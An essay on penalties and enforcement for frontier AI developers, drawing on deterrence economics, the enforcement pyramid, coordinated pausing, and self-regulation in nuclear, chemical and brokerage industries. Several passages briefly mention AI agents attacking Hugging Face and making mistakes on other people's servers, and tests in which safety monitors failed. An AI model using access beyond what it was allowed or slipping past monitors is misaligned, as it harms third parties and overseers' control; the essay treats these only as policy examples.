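A developer that weighs only the next penalty will keep breaching until the regulator has caught it twice. With an even chance of detection, this takes four breaches on average. The developer gains $200 million, pays $11 million in penalties and then complies. But the chance of irrecoverable harm over four breaches is 1 − 0.98^4, or about 8%. If ten developers independently did the same, the chance of at least one causing such harm would be about 55%.

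Better detection reduces the risk but can't eliminate it. Even if the regulator caught every breach, the developer would stop only after two, at a cumulative risk of about 4%. If the regulator caught one breach in five, the $200 million penalty would have an expected cost of only $40 million, and the developer would never stop.

In this example, looking further ahead does not make a developer more careful. Under the schedule, the penalties are light the first two times a company is caught, and a company that never commits a breach gains nothing from that leniency. A far-sighted developer would hold back only to save the light penalties for a more profitable breach, and the most profitable breach could easily be one of the most dangerous.

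### Why repeat offenders might pay more

There is nevertheless an economic argument for basing penalties on an offender's record. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence*, pointed out that someone considering a first offence will realise that a conviction would raise the penalty for any later one. The threat of a higher second penalty can therefore deter the first offence too.

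This works only on someone who thinks they might face that second penalty. The developer in the example plans to stop in time, so it doesn't expect to pay the $200 million. But suppose it also expects two accidental breaches in later years, whatever it does now. Those would cost it about $3 million in expected penalties with a clean record, about $58 million with one detection on file, and $200 million with two. The developer then does best to stop breaching deliberately after its first detection, which takes two deliberate breaches on average instead of four. The risk from deliberate breaches falls from about 8% to about 4%.

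Emons (2007), in *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders*, found that when law-abiding people can offend by accident, penalties should rise with repetition if the gain from an offence is large, and fall if it is small. In this model, rising penalties make honesty more attractive without making a life of crime less so, because an honest person's occasional accidents are punished lightly.

Without accidents, the same economist's results point the other way. Emons (2001), in *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, studied offenders who can offend twice and have a fixed amount of wealth to lose. Take an offender with $250 million who would gain $50 million from each offence. Emons's equations give the lowest detection rate that prevents both offences:

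| Penalty for a first offence | Penalty for a second offence | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Nothing | 25% |
| $125 million | $125 million | 40% |
| $50 million | $200 million | 100% |

An offender faces the second penalty only after incurring the first, so a dollar threatened for the first offence deters more than a dollar reserved for the second. This argument assumes that the offender's wealth is fixed. Frontier developers raise new money all the time, so the assumption describes them poorly when the penalty is an ordinary fine. It fits better when the penalty would take most of what the company has.

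A government might also hesitate to leave a second offence unpunished. Emons (2004), in *Subgame-Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, found that a government would keep the falling schedule after a first offence only if the gain and harm from the offence were not too large; otherwise, equal penalties for both offences were best. Endres and Rundshagen (2016), in *Optimal Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, found that the best schedule also depends heavily on how long the relationship between offender and authority is expected to last.

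Even Polinsky and Shavell's scheme, as Emons describes it, imposes the maximum penalty on young first-time offenders and is lenient towards older people caught for the first time. The equivalent for AI would let a developer earn a reduced penalty through years of good conduct, but would not reduce the penalty for a new company's first breach.

Miceli (2012), in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*, reviewed this literature and found that models based on the standard approach generally favour flat or falling penalties. Miceli then built a model in which rising ones can be best. Some offenders are beyond deterrence, punishing them costs society something, and the authorities can't tell in advance who they are. A low first penalty saves the expense of punishing the incorrigible harshly, at the price of tolerating early offences by everyone else. If all the offenders whom a penalty can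 deter stand to gain the same amount *g*, a low first penalty followed by a high one is cheaper for society than a high first penalty when

d × h < (1 − d) × c × g,

where *d* is the share of offenders whom a penalty can deter, *h* is the harm from each offence and *c* is the cost to society of each dollar of penalty.

Suppose that penalties can deter nine developers in ten, that each dollar of penalty costs society a dollar, and that *g* is $50 million. The low first penalty is then cheaper only if a breach does less than about $5.6 million of harm. A 2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion is an expected harm of $20 billion, thousands of times that limit. Miceli was writing about ordinary crime, and any figures used to apply his inequality to an AI regulator would be guesses like these. But harm appears on only one side of the inequality, so a large enough harm always rules out the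 low first penalty as long as penalties can deter some developers.

### Harm larger than a company can pay for

Raising a fine adds no deterrence once the fine exceeds what the violator can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) considered people and firms that might cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats liability for $100,000 the same as liability for $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. Shavell gave the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets whose nuclear plant could cause billions in losses. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

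In Shavell's model, the best level of care *x* for society minimises x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the chance of an accident and L is the loss. A firm that is indifferent to risk, has assets of only *y* and must pay whenever it causes harm minimises x + p(x)y instead. A precaution that cost $1 billion and lowered the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would reduce society's expected losses by $10 billion. It would reduce the expected losses of a developer worth $100 billion by only $100 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

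An article in the magazine Noema argues that if an AI system killed a million people, compensation would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. The company would therefore have no financial reason to care whether the death toll might be even higher.

The worked example left out the developer's own survival, which gives it some reason for caution. If a disaster would destroy a company worth $100 billion, a 2% chance of it is an expected loss of $2 billion, and no sensible company would run that risk for $50 million. The example therefore describes a developer that believes the risk is much lower, or one whose managers expect to escape the consequences. A company worth $100 billion would find the breach worthwhile if it believed the risk was below 0.05%. For a society facing a $10 trillion loss, a $50 million gain doesn't justify the breach at any risk above 0.0005%.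 Between those two figures, the fear of ruin is too weak to deter the developer, and the risks are so small that the developer and its critics could argue about them indefinitely.

Managers' incentives can differ from the company's. Pommey (2026) modelled firms made up of people who may be unable to pay the penalties imposed on them. In this model, it matters how a regulator divides a penalty among those responsible, contrary to the usual result. Fining the company may therefore have quite a different effect from fining the executive who skipped a safety test.

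Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes the required care owes nothing. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, so each extra dollar spent on care only makes payment less likely, whereas under negligence the last dollar needed to meet the standard removes the liability altogether. By the same logic, a penalty for skipping a named test can work even if it is tiny compared with the disaster the test might prevent, because the penalty only has to outweigh what the firm saves by skipping the test. This is a good reason to penalize breaches of safety commitments rather than wait for the harm.

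### What a high first penalty costs

If the regulator in the worked example charged $200 million for the first breach it detected, the expected penalty would be $100 million, twice the $50 million gain. The developer would never deliberately breach, and the 8% risk would disappear. Any first penalty above $100 million would have this effect.

A large first penalty would fall most heavily on honest companies. Suppose a developer discovers that one of its teams forgot to run a required test. Under the rising schedule, admitting a first breach costs $1 million and keeping quiet costs $0.5 million on average. The difference is so small that a company with any concern for its reputation would probably own up. If the first penalty were $200 million, keeping quiet would cost $100 million on average, saving the company $100 million compared with admitting the mistake.

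Concealment would then weaken the deterrent. If companies hid their breaches well enough to push the chance of detection below 25%, the expected penalty would fall below $50 million and deliberate breaches would be profitable again. The regulator would also learn less about how tests go wrong and have fewer chances to correct a problem before it became serious.

A discount for self-reporting can fix much of this. In the example, the regulator could charge between $50 million and $100 million for a self-reported breach. A developer couldn't profit by breaching and then confessing, and confessing would still cost less than staying silent. But the fine would still be very large for forgetting a test. If the regulator could measure the developer's gain, it could take that amount plus a small fine, so an honest mistake that gained nothing would cost little. However, gains from a few weeks' head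 start are hard to measure, and the developer would know far more about them than the regulator.

Wrongful penalties raise a similar difficulty. Stigler noted that punishing innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the difference between how the innocent and the guilty are treated. Emons summarises a model by Chu, Hu and Huang in which the authorities can reduce this harm by penalising a first offence slightly less and a repeat offence slightly more, since they are much less likely to convict an innocent person twice. The model supports a small increase for repeat offences, but that support doesn't extend to a schedule that multiplies the penalty by 200 between the first and third detections.

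### The enforcement pyramid and the catastrophe objection

Regulators can combine leniency and severity more flexibly. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed that regulators display an enforcement pyramid, an ordered set of responses from persuasion at the base to closure at the top. Gunningham and Sinclair (2017), in *Smart regulation*, draw one with seven layers: persuasion, a warning letter, an administrative notice, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of a licence and loss of the licence. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up if the company resists and comes back down if it cooperates. The pyramid narrows towards the top because the regulator expects to use the harsher responses less often.

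Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the tougher the sanction at the top of the pyramid, the less often an agency will have to resort to tough enforcement, because companies will prefer to settle matters by conversation. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* contrasts this dynamic escalation with Becker's kind of deterrence, which it regards as passive and rather ineffective. That criticism applies to the worked example, where the developer could read the whole schedule in advance and plan around it. A regulator free to jump to $200 million in response to bad faith would have been harder to exploit, provided it could recognise bad faith.

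Ayres and Braithwaite also describe a pyramid of regulatory strategies for whole industries, with self-regulation at its base. One of its middle layers is enforced self-regulation, in which companies write their own rules, a public body ratifies them, and the state steps in when private enforcement fails. California's SB 53 resembles this arrangement but largely omits public ratification.

The pyramid's critics made an exception for catastrophes early on. In *Designing Smart Regulation*, which abridges the last chapter of Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky's 1998 book *Smart Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair write that a graduated response is "inappropriate because the risks are too high" where there is a serious risk of irreversible loss or catastrophic damage. The species may be extinct, or the nuclear plant may have exploded, before the regulator has worked out how far up the pyramid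 it needs to go.

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, are more guarded than Gunningham and Sinclair. They say that with potentially catastrophic risks it "may not be feasible" to climb the pyramid layer by layer, and that the right reaction may be to go straight to the higher levels. Gunningham and Sinclair would instead apply several instruments at once, including a regulatory safety net, so that protection doesn't depend entirely on deterring the company.

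Gunningham and Sinclair's 2017 version narrows the wording to a serious risk of "imminent" irreversible loss or catastrophic damage. Under that wording, a test skipped several months before a model's release might not fall under the exception, because the regulator would still have time to escalate. The 1998 chapter also praises a scheme that gradually increased pressure on American nuclear operators, so it clearly supports escalation in at least one dangerous industry.

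Gunningham and Sinclair name a second exception, which gets less attention but may fit AI just as well. Escalation requires repeated contact between the regulator and the company. If the regulator has only one chance to influence a decision, a stronger first response may be justified, particularly when the risk is high. A developer makes few decisions as important as whether to start its largest training run or release its most capable model, and by the time it receives a warning letter about one, it may already be facing a different one.

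Baldwin and Black add that companies often respond more to competition than to their regulator. They suggest that where research shows a group of firms does not respond to advice, the regulator should start higher up the scale of sanctions. Frontier developers may respond to advice on some questions but not on others. For example, a company may welcome advice on how to run a biological test but be indifferent to advice that would delay a release by two months.

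### Keeping the pyramid for precursor breaches

A regulator can use graduated penalties for precursor breaches and reserve the power to stop work for breaches that might lead directly to irrecoverable harm. Gunningham and Sinclair provide the basic design, although they don't present it as an answer to the catastrophe objection. They recommend triggers, such as random inspections, independent audits and compulsory reports, that set off tougher measures when milder ones fail. There should be a buffer zone between each trigger and the harm, and it should be larger when a failure would matter more. When Australia phased out a group of ozone-depleting chemicals, it set the level that would trigger compulsory quotas well below its limit under international law.

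The worked example suggests a way to sort breaches by risk. The developer breached four times while climbing the ladder. If society would accept a total risk of one in 10,000 from a developer that is still learning to comply, the ladder suits breaches that each carry a risk below one in 40,000. A late report about a weak model may qualify. A 2% risk is 800 times that limit, so preventing a breach that carries it requires other means.

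The risk a breach poses is often unknown until afterwards. Skipping a test is harmless if the model would have passed, but nobody knows whether it would have. The same lapse can be trivial for a small model and serious for one near a dangerous threshold. The regulator should therefore sort breaches by what the model might plausibly be able to do, and not only by which rule the developer broke. OpenAI's precautionary pause on GPT-6 Astra followed a version of this principle.

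A stop order avoids both Becker's problem and Shavell's, because it doesn't have to outweigh the developer's gain and the developer's assets don't limit its effect. But the authority may order a pause that wasn't needed. Suppose that each pause costs $1 billion and that a justified one prevents a 2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The authority would then break even if only one order in twenty were justified. If the chance of disaster were 0.1%, every order would have to be justified to break even.

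Courts could also grade penalties for near misses. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil notes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes that nobody could compensate. Weil would have courts "pull forward" this liability by adding punitive damages to smaller cases, where there is a victim to compensate and a company still able to pay. Such a rule might cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

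Suppose a reckless practice has a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million, and a 10% chance of causing a small accident. To make the developer bear the full expected loss, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages each time the small accident happened. A large company could pay that. If the chance of disaster were 2%, the punitive damages would have to be $200 billion, and a developer worth $100 billion would be judgment-proof again.

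Weil would allow these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. Otherwise, as *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges, companies would have a strong incentive to eliminate warning shots without doing much to reduce the catastrophic risk. A developer might stop its agents from making conspicuous mistakes on other people's servers without fixing whatever led them to access those servers. The formula is meant to account for how closely the two risks are correlated, which a court would probably find very hard to estimate.

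Weil also accepts that the scheme can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. If a danger gives no warning, there will be no case in which to award the damages, and if the people running a company expect no warning, the scheme will not deter them. American law would also have to change. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two obstacles, the need to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive damages.

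Weil still wants liability at the centre of AI policy. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law as a gap-filler until governments set up proper regulation. Their view seems more convincing for irrecoverable harm that comes without warning, because Weil's own account of liability's limits leaves that case for others to handle.

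### Starting higher as capability rises

Another way to adapt the pyramid is to raise the bottom step as models become more dangerous. The first penalty would be $1 million for a breach involving a weak model, $10 million for one involving a model above a first threshold, and $200 million for one involving the most dangerous models. In the worked example, starting at $10 million makes the developer stop after one detection, which cuts the risk from about 8% to about 4%, and starting at $200 million prevents deliberate breaches altogether.

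Only steps with an expected cost above the gain have this effect. Even a first penalty of $90 million would not deter the breach, because at 50% detection it costs the developer $45 million on average, which is less than the gain. The gain tends to grow with capability. If a more advanced model makes the same breach worth $500 million, the first penalty has to exceed $1 billion at the same detection rate. Penalties fixed in a statute could become too low to deter breaches within a few generations of models.

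Insurance requirements can rise in the same way. Weil's framework includes compulsory liability insurance that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk he gave there in February. The insurance has to be compulsory because people who could not pay for all the harm they might cause have less reason to buy it (Shavell, 1986). If a person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on his victims, so he may sensibly buy none. Shavell (2005) examined minimum asset and insurance requirements as a response. These either exclude companies that could not pay for the harm they cause or make them pay a price that reflects the danger.

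No insurer can pay for irrecoverable harm, and insurance improves safety only when the insurer can see what the company does. Shavell's example was a nuclear operator that has less reason to train its staff once it is insured, because the insurer can't tell how well they are trained. An insurer could check whether an AI developer had installed a particular security system, but would find it much harder to judge whether the developer's researchers took an ambiguous test result seriously.

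Raising the first penalty for models with a higher rating also gives developers that test their own models a reason to rate them lower. If the higher rating multiplies that penalty by 200, a developer has a strong reason to find that its latest model falls just short of it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a similar judgement. This reply therefore requires outside testers whose access and pay don't depend on what they find.

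### Responding before the harm

The word "imminent" suggests that a regulator can still escalate through the pyramid of sanctions, or at least a short one, if it can detect a breach and respond before the breach causes irrecoverable harm. Otherwise, the size of the penalty matters only to companies that would have considered it before the breach.

California took four months to sue over the attack on Hugging Face, which had lasted less than three days. A lawsuit can change what the company does next year, but it comes too late to stop an attack that short. Only someone who is already watching and authorised to act, such as the operator of a monitoring system that halts suspicious tasks, can intervene in time. Even such monitoring may fail, as the tests of Astra's monitors showed.

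Governments can save time by deciding in advance. Gunningham and Sinclair compare three environmental schemes that began with voluntary promises from industry:

- The United States implied that it would legislate if companies failed to cut greenhouse gas emissions, without saying how or when.
- New Zealand said openly that missed targets would bring a carbon tax.
- Australia wrote its quotas for ozone-damaging chemicals into law, so that they would take effect automatically if the industry missed its targets.

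The Australian version left the least room for hesitation or lobbying after the failure, and reversing it would have required a new law. An equivalent for AI would be a permission that lapses. A developer could keep training a model above a certain threshold only while it had a current test result on file with an outside body. If it missed the test, it would lose the permission that day, without an investigation or a decision about blame. The regulator would still need a way to check that the developer had stopped training.

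Some harms leave no time to respond. Once a developer publishes a model's weights or thieves steal them, no order can bring the copies back. Checks have to come before any step that could cause such harm, and the buffer zone has to be wide because nobody knows exactly how much time would pass between a breach and a disaster.

Stopping a single developer creates another problem, because its rivals carry on. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers stop together. Each developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the others learn of the result and pause related work. The developers then analyse the capability, put safeguards in place and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

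A shared pause isn't a sanction, because it follows from a test result and needs no finding of fault. It makes sanctions more effective by reducing the gain from a breach, which the expected penalty must exceed in Becker's inequality. Suppose most of the $50 million gain from hiding a bad result comes from staying ahead of rivals. If the rivals pause too, hiding it might be worth only $5 million, and at 50% detection any penalty above $10 million would deter it. The first penalty in a fairly modest schedule could then be large enough to deter hiding without threatening to ruin an honest company.

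This works only if the rivals pause, and each would gain by secretly continuing. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a collective agreement, hire a single auditor to test all their models, or obey a legal requirement. A shared auditor would make concealment harder, because no company would be the only judge of its own results. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett consider a serious obstacle. A legal requirement would largely remove that risk, but the government would have to be able to verify a pause at several companies at once.

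## How other hazardous industries discipline their members

Competitors in some industries inspect one another and penalise poor performance, usually because an accident at one company would hurt them all. Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and stockbrokers have each built such a system, though the systems' powers differ greatly. Their records are a better guide to frontier developers than those of the villages, because the members are companies with shareholders, lawyers and secrets.

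### How nuclear operators grade one another

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It is a private non-profit, and most of its directors are chief executives of the utilities it inspects. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO after the 2010 spill as a possible model for the oil industry.

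At that time INPO sent a team of about 20 people to every nuclear site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff from other utilities who joined for that one inspection. They spent two weeks analysing data from the site, two weeks at the plant and a week or two reviewing their findings. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to treat safety as ticking boxes.

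INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 triggered a shutdown, although INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president met privately with the 26 utility chief executives and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others at that meeting. At the dinner for everyone attending, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

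INPO doesn't fine anyone, but a poor grade makes a site's insurance more expensive. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, can see the grades and charges well-rated sites less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight. No utility had tried this, and the oil spill commission reported that the insurer's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover from one that did.

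INPO now also monitors plants continuously. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive described four levels of engagement with plants. Just under 70% of plants are at the lowest level, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030. INPO also counts "consequential events", which it treats as precursors to more serious ones, and aims to halve them over a decade. The industry has beaten its target every year, by INPO's own measure.

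The oil spill commission credited INPO with part of a large improvement in nuclear safety since the 1980s, including fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO's influence is hard to separate from the government's. The utilities also had a commercial reason to improve, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. A frontier developer recovers much less of what it spends on a safety test, especially if the test delays a release.

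### What it took to change Peach Bottom

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, gave the first in-depth account of this system and judged it a surprising success. As the title suggests, operators put up with it because an accident at one plant threatens them all. The best-known test of INPO's power was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran and partly owned. INPO's president, Zack Pate, told its history in a letter to the company's board in January 1988, and Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the government for the company.

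| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the company's two top executives |
| December 1985 | INPO inspects again, earlier than usual, and gives the lowest grade, 5 |
| January to May 1986 | Pate writes to the chief executive and meets him privately; INPO makes a progress visit |
| October 1986 | Another early inspection raises the grade to 4 |
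| March 1987 | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) orders the plant to shut down |
| August 1987 | Pate tells a committee of the board that the company's improvements are unlikely to last |
| September 1987 | INPO gives the plant a 5 again |
| January 1988 | Pate asks the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC |

The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's order. Pate's letter instead attributes the order to reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. They told management what they saw, and when nothing improved they went to the NRC. Witnesses later described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

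Pate's chronology does not mention sleeping operators until the month of the shutdown. INPO had correctly warned about low standards and poor supervision for more than two years, but the plant closed because whistleblowers reported that operators were sleeping. Even after the shutdown, the company resisted showing INPO its internal investigation. The chief operating officer let an INPO manager read the file only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

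INPO's pressure seems to have mattered most after the shutdown. The company had removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager, but Pate complained that nobody at headquarters had been held responsible for the failure. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs, and other utilities learned that INPO could help force out a company's leaders. By then the government had closed the plant, and the company needed the government's permission to restart it.

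Peach Bottom ran for almost 15 months after INPO told its executives about the first rating of 5. A frontier developer can release several models in that time. Privately escalating concerns from managers to executives to directors can change how a company is run, but at Peach Bottom it was too slow to stop dangerous conduct that was already under way.

### Colours for warning signs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its own graduated system in 2000. Inspectors look for problems that could lead to an accident, and the NRC colour-codes each finding by its importance for safety. Green means very low, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, the NRC combines these findings with 17 performance indicators every quarter and places each reactor in one of five columns of an "action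 matrix".

| Column | The NRC's name for it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Licensee response | Routine inspection |
| 2 | Regulatory response | An extra inspection and more attention from the regional office |
| 3 | Degraded performance | A wider extra inspection |
| 4 | Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | A much broader inspection and attention from headquarters |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

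The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process* summary reports that in 2016 one white indicator, for events that can start an accident, moved the Salem 2 reactor in New Jersey into column 2 and led to one additional inspection. Several white findings can move a plant further, and a single red one moves it to column 4 even if it had no earlier problems. The matrix therefore penalizes repeated problems but also lets the NRC respond strongly to a first problem that is serious.

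On the lower steps, operators face inspections instead of fines. This is a sensible first response when nobody knows whether a lapse was isolated, because inspections burden an honest operator fairly little and give the regulator the information it needs before deciding on anything harsher. A frontier developer that skipped a test could similarly be required to accept outside testers for its next model. This penalty would be mild, but unlike a small fine, it would also reduce the risk.

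The matrix failed badly within two years. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick, not designed for the purpose, was holding back the high-pressure coolant. The NRC had regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and was giving it routine inspections. The corrosion had been growing for years, but a regulator can escalate only in response to problems that inspectors find.

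The NRC had also come close to ordering the plant to shut. In August 2001 it asked operators of similar reactors to check for cracks in the part of the lid where the leak turned out to be. The company wanted to wait until its next refuelling, so NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year, but then accepted a compromise date in February. The lining held for the extra weeks. The NRC kept the plant shut for two years and in 2005 proposed a record fine of more than $5 million, but neither step could have helped if the lining had burst.

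Reactors can also be slow to return to the better columns. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) concluded that neither the matrix nor the system before it was effective, because reactors spent too long in the worse columns. It cited Palo Verde in Arizona as an example of the matrix at its best, where all three reactors spent more than four years of the decade outside column 1.

### A chemical code without penalties

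The American chemical industry tried a much gentler approach. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Members assessed their own progress and set their own targets. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never did.

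King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic emissions that facilities must file with the government. The sample included 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and because members were large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

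A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox calculated each facility's emissions as

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₂₄₆e₂₄₆,

where *e* is the number of pounds of a chemical that the facility released and *w* is the chemical's toxicity weight. They took the weights from the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. That limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then compared each facility with what they would expect from its size and line of business.

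Companies with dirtier facilities were more likely to join the programme. Members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. This difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, so they were cautious about saying that membership made companies worse, but they found no sign that it helped. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but the decline sped up after 1990 only among companies outside the programme.

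King and Lenox suspected that membership worked as a smoke screen. Because outsiders could not tell the members apart, a company could join and share the improved reputation while leaving the expensive work to others. The Seoul commitments carry a similar risk, because a developer with weak safeguards gains respectability by signing the same text as a careful one and has no reason under that text to fear being found out.

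### What expulsion and outside checks added

Chemical distributors, which store and deliver the manufacturers' products, were stricter. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how their association suspended several companies for missing its first self-assessment deadline in 1992. All of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 the association expelled three companies that refused to send their policies to an outside verifier, and it later expelled nine more for refusing site inspections. Companies that failed an inspection had a year to fix the problems and had to pay for a second visit.

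The distributors accepted this because manufacturers wanted proof that their chemicals were being handled safely, and could take their business elsewhere if they didn't get it. Inspections through the association also spared distributors a separate audit from every manufacturer. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large companies enforce them on the businesses they trade with.

A study by Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash gives limited support for using the threat of expulsion. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises the study, which covered four trade association programmes and more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles and paper. More polluting companies tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner companies tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling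 members. With only four programmes, something else about them could explain the difference. The result also concerns which companies join, so it doesn't show that the threat of expulsion improved any company's behaviour.

Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

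Certifiers may have checked that companies had safety procedures without testing whether the procedures worked. Nash explains that the association's earlier, optional verification did this with companies' plans for responding to transport accidents. An auditor could similarly confirm that a frontier developer has a safety framework, a risk committee and a signed report for every model, but fail to notice that any competent attacker could get around one of its safeguards.

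Responsible Care's record before 2005 is better on accidents than on emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Its main estimate is that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. A second method put the reduction at only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. An explosion damages a company's own plant, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people. If this explains the difference between accidents and emissions, a code without penalties may help companies avoid harm to themselves but do little to protect others.

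### Brokers who cannot resign

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private self-regulator that oversees about 3,000 American brokerage firms and the people who work for them. Its penalties rise from a censure (a formal reprimand) through fines and suspensions to expelling a firm or barring a person from the industry. Its guidelines recommend a range of penalties for each type of offence and heavier ones for repeat offenders.

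Some first offences draw the heaviest sanction. FINRA normally bars brokers who steal a client's money, whatever the amount, and brokers who ignore its demands for documents or testimony altogether. It cannot issue subpoenas, so without the threat of a bar, a broker with something to hide would do best to say nothing. An AI industry body would need a similar rule, because the worst offenders would refuse an inspection if the penalty for refusing were lower than the penalty for what inspectors might find.

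Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to FINRA by law, so a firm that resigns has to give up that business. Individuals can't escape discipline by quitting either, because FINRA can still bring a case against them for at least two years after they leave. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government regulator, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI body with the same power might face the same restriction, which would delay its most severe penalty.

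The SEC's voluntary scheme fared much worse. From 2004, it let large investment banks that chose to join assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the scheme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed", as the oil spill commission recounts.

Compulsory membership does not guarantee good inspection. FINRA and the SEC both oversaw Bernard Madoff's firm, and neither uncovered his enormous fraud before he confessed in 2008. Investors have since recovered much of the money they put in. FINRA's system of graduated sanctions can tolerate such mistakes because courts can often return at least some of the stolen money.

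### What a handful of AI developers could borrow

| | INPO | Responsible Care | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Teams of peers and permanent staff visit every plant | Self-assessment at first, outside certification from 2005 | Can demand records and testimony |
| Leaving | Possible, but puts insurance at risk | Easy | Means giving up the business |
| Government backing | The NRC can shut a plant | Regulators enforce pollution law, but not the code | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties |
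| Shared cost of a failure | Very high | Mostly reputation | Members help to fund limited compensation when a broker fails |

The shared cost of an accident is highest in nuclear power, partly because of the law. In the United States, if the damages exceed a plant's own liability insurance, every reactor owner has to contribute to the compensation, so each utility has a financial interest in how well the others maintain their plants. Frontier developers have no such arrangement. A disaster at one company might bring strict regulation on the others, but a smaller failure could win them that company's customers. If every developer had to pay into a compensation fund after an accident at any of them, they would have a stronger reason to watch one another. The fund would be useful for earlier, smaller accidents, since it could not compensate anyone for irrecoverable harm.

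Peer pressure should be easier to apply among frontier AI developers because there are so few of them. Their chief executives could meet privately, as those of INPO's members do, and each would know whose model had received a poor rating of 4. But expulsion would be harder to use. FINRA can expel one of 3,000 firms and still oversee almost the whole market. A body that expelled one of five leading AI developers would no longer oversee a fifth of the companies it was set up to watch, so it would probably hesitate. Any such body, including the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, needs penalties that keep an offending member inside and under closer inspection.

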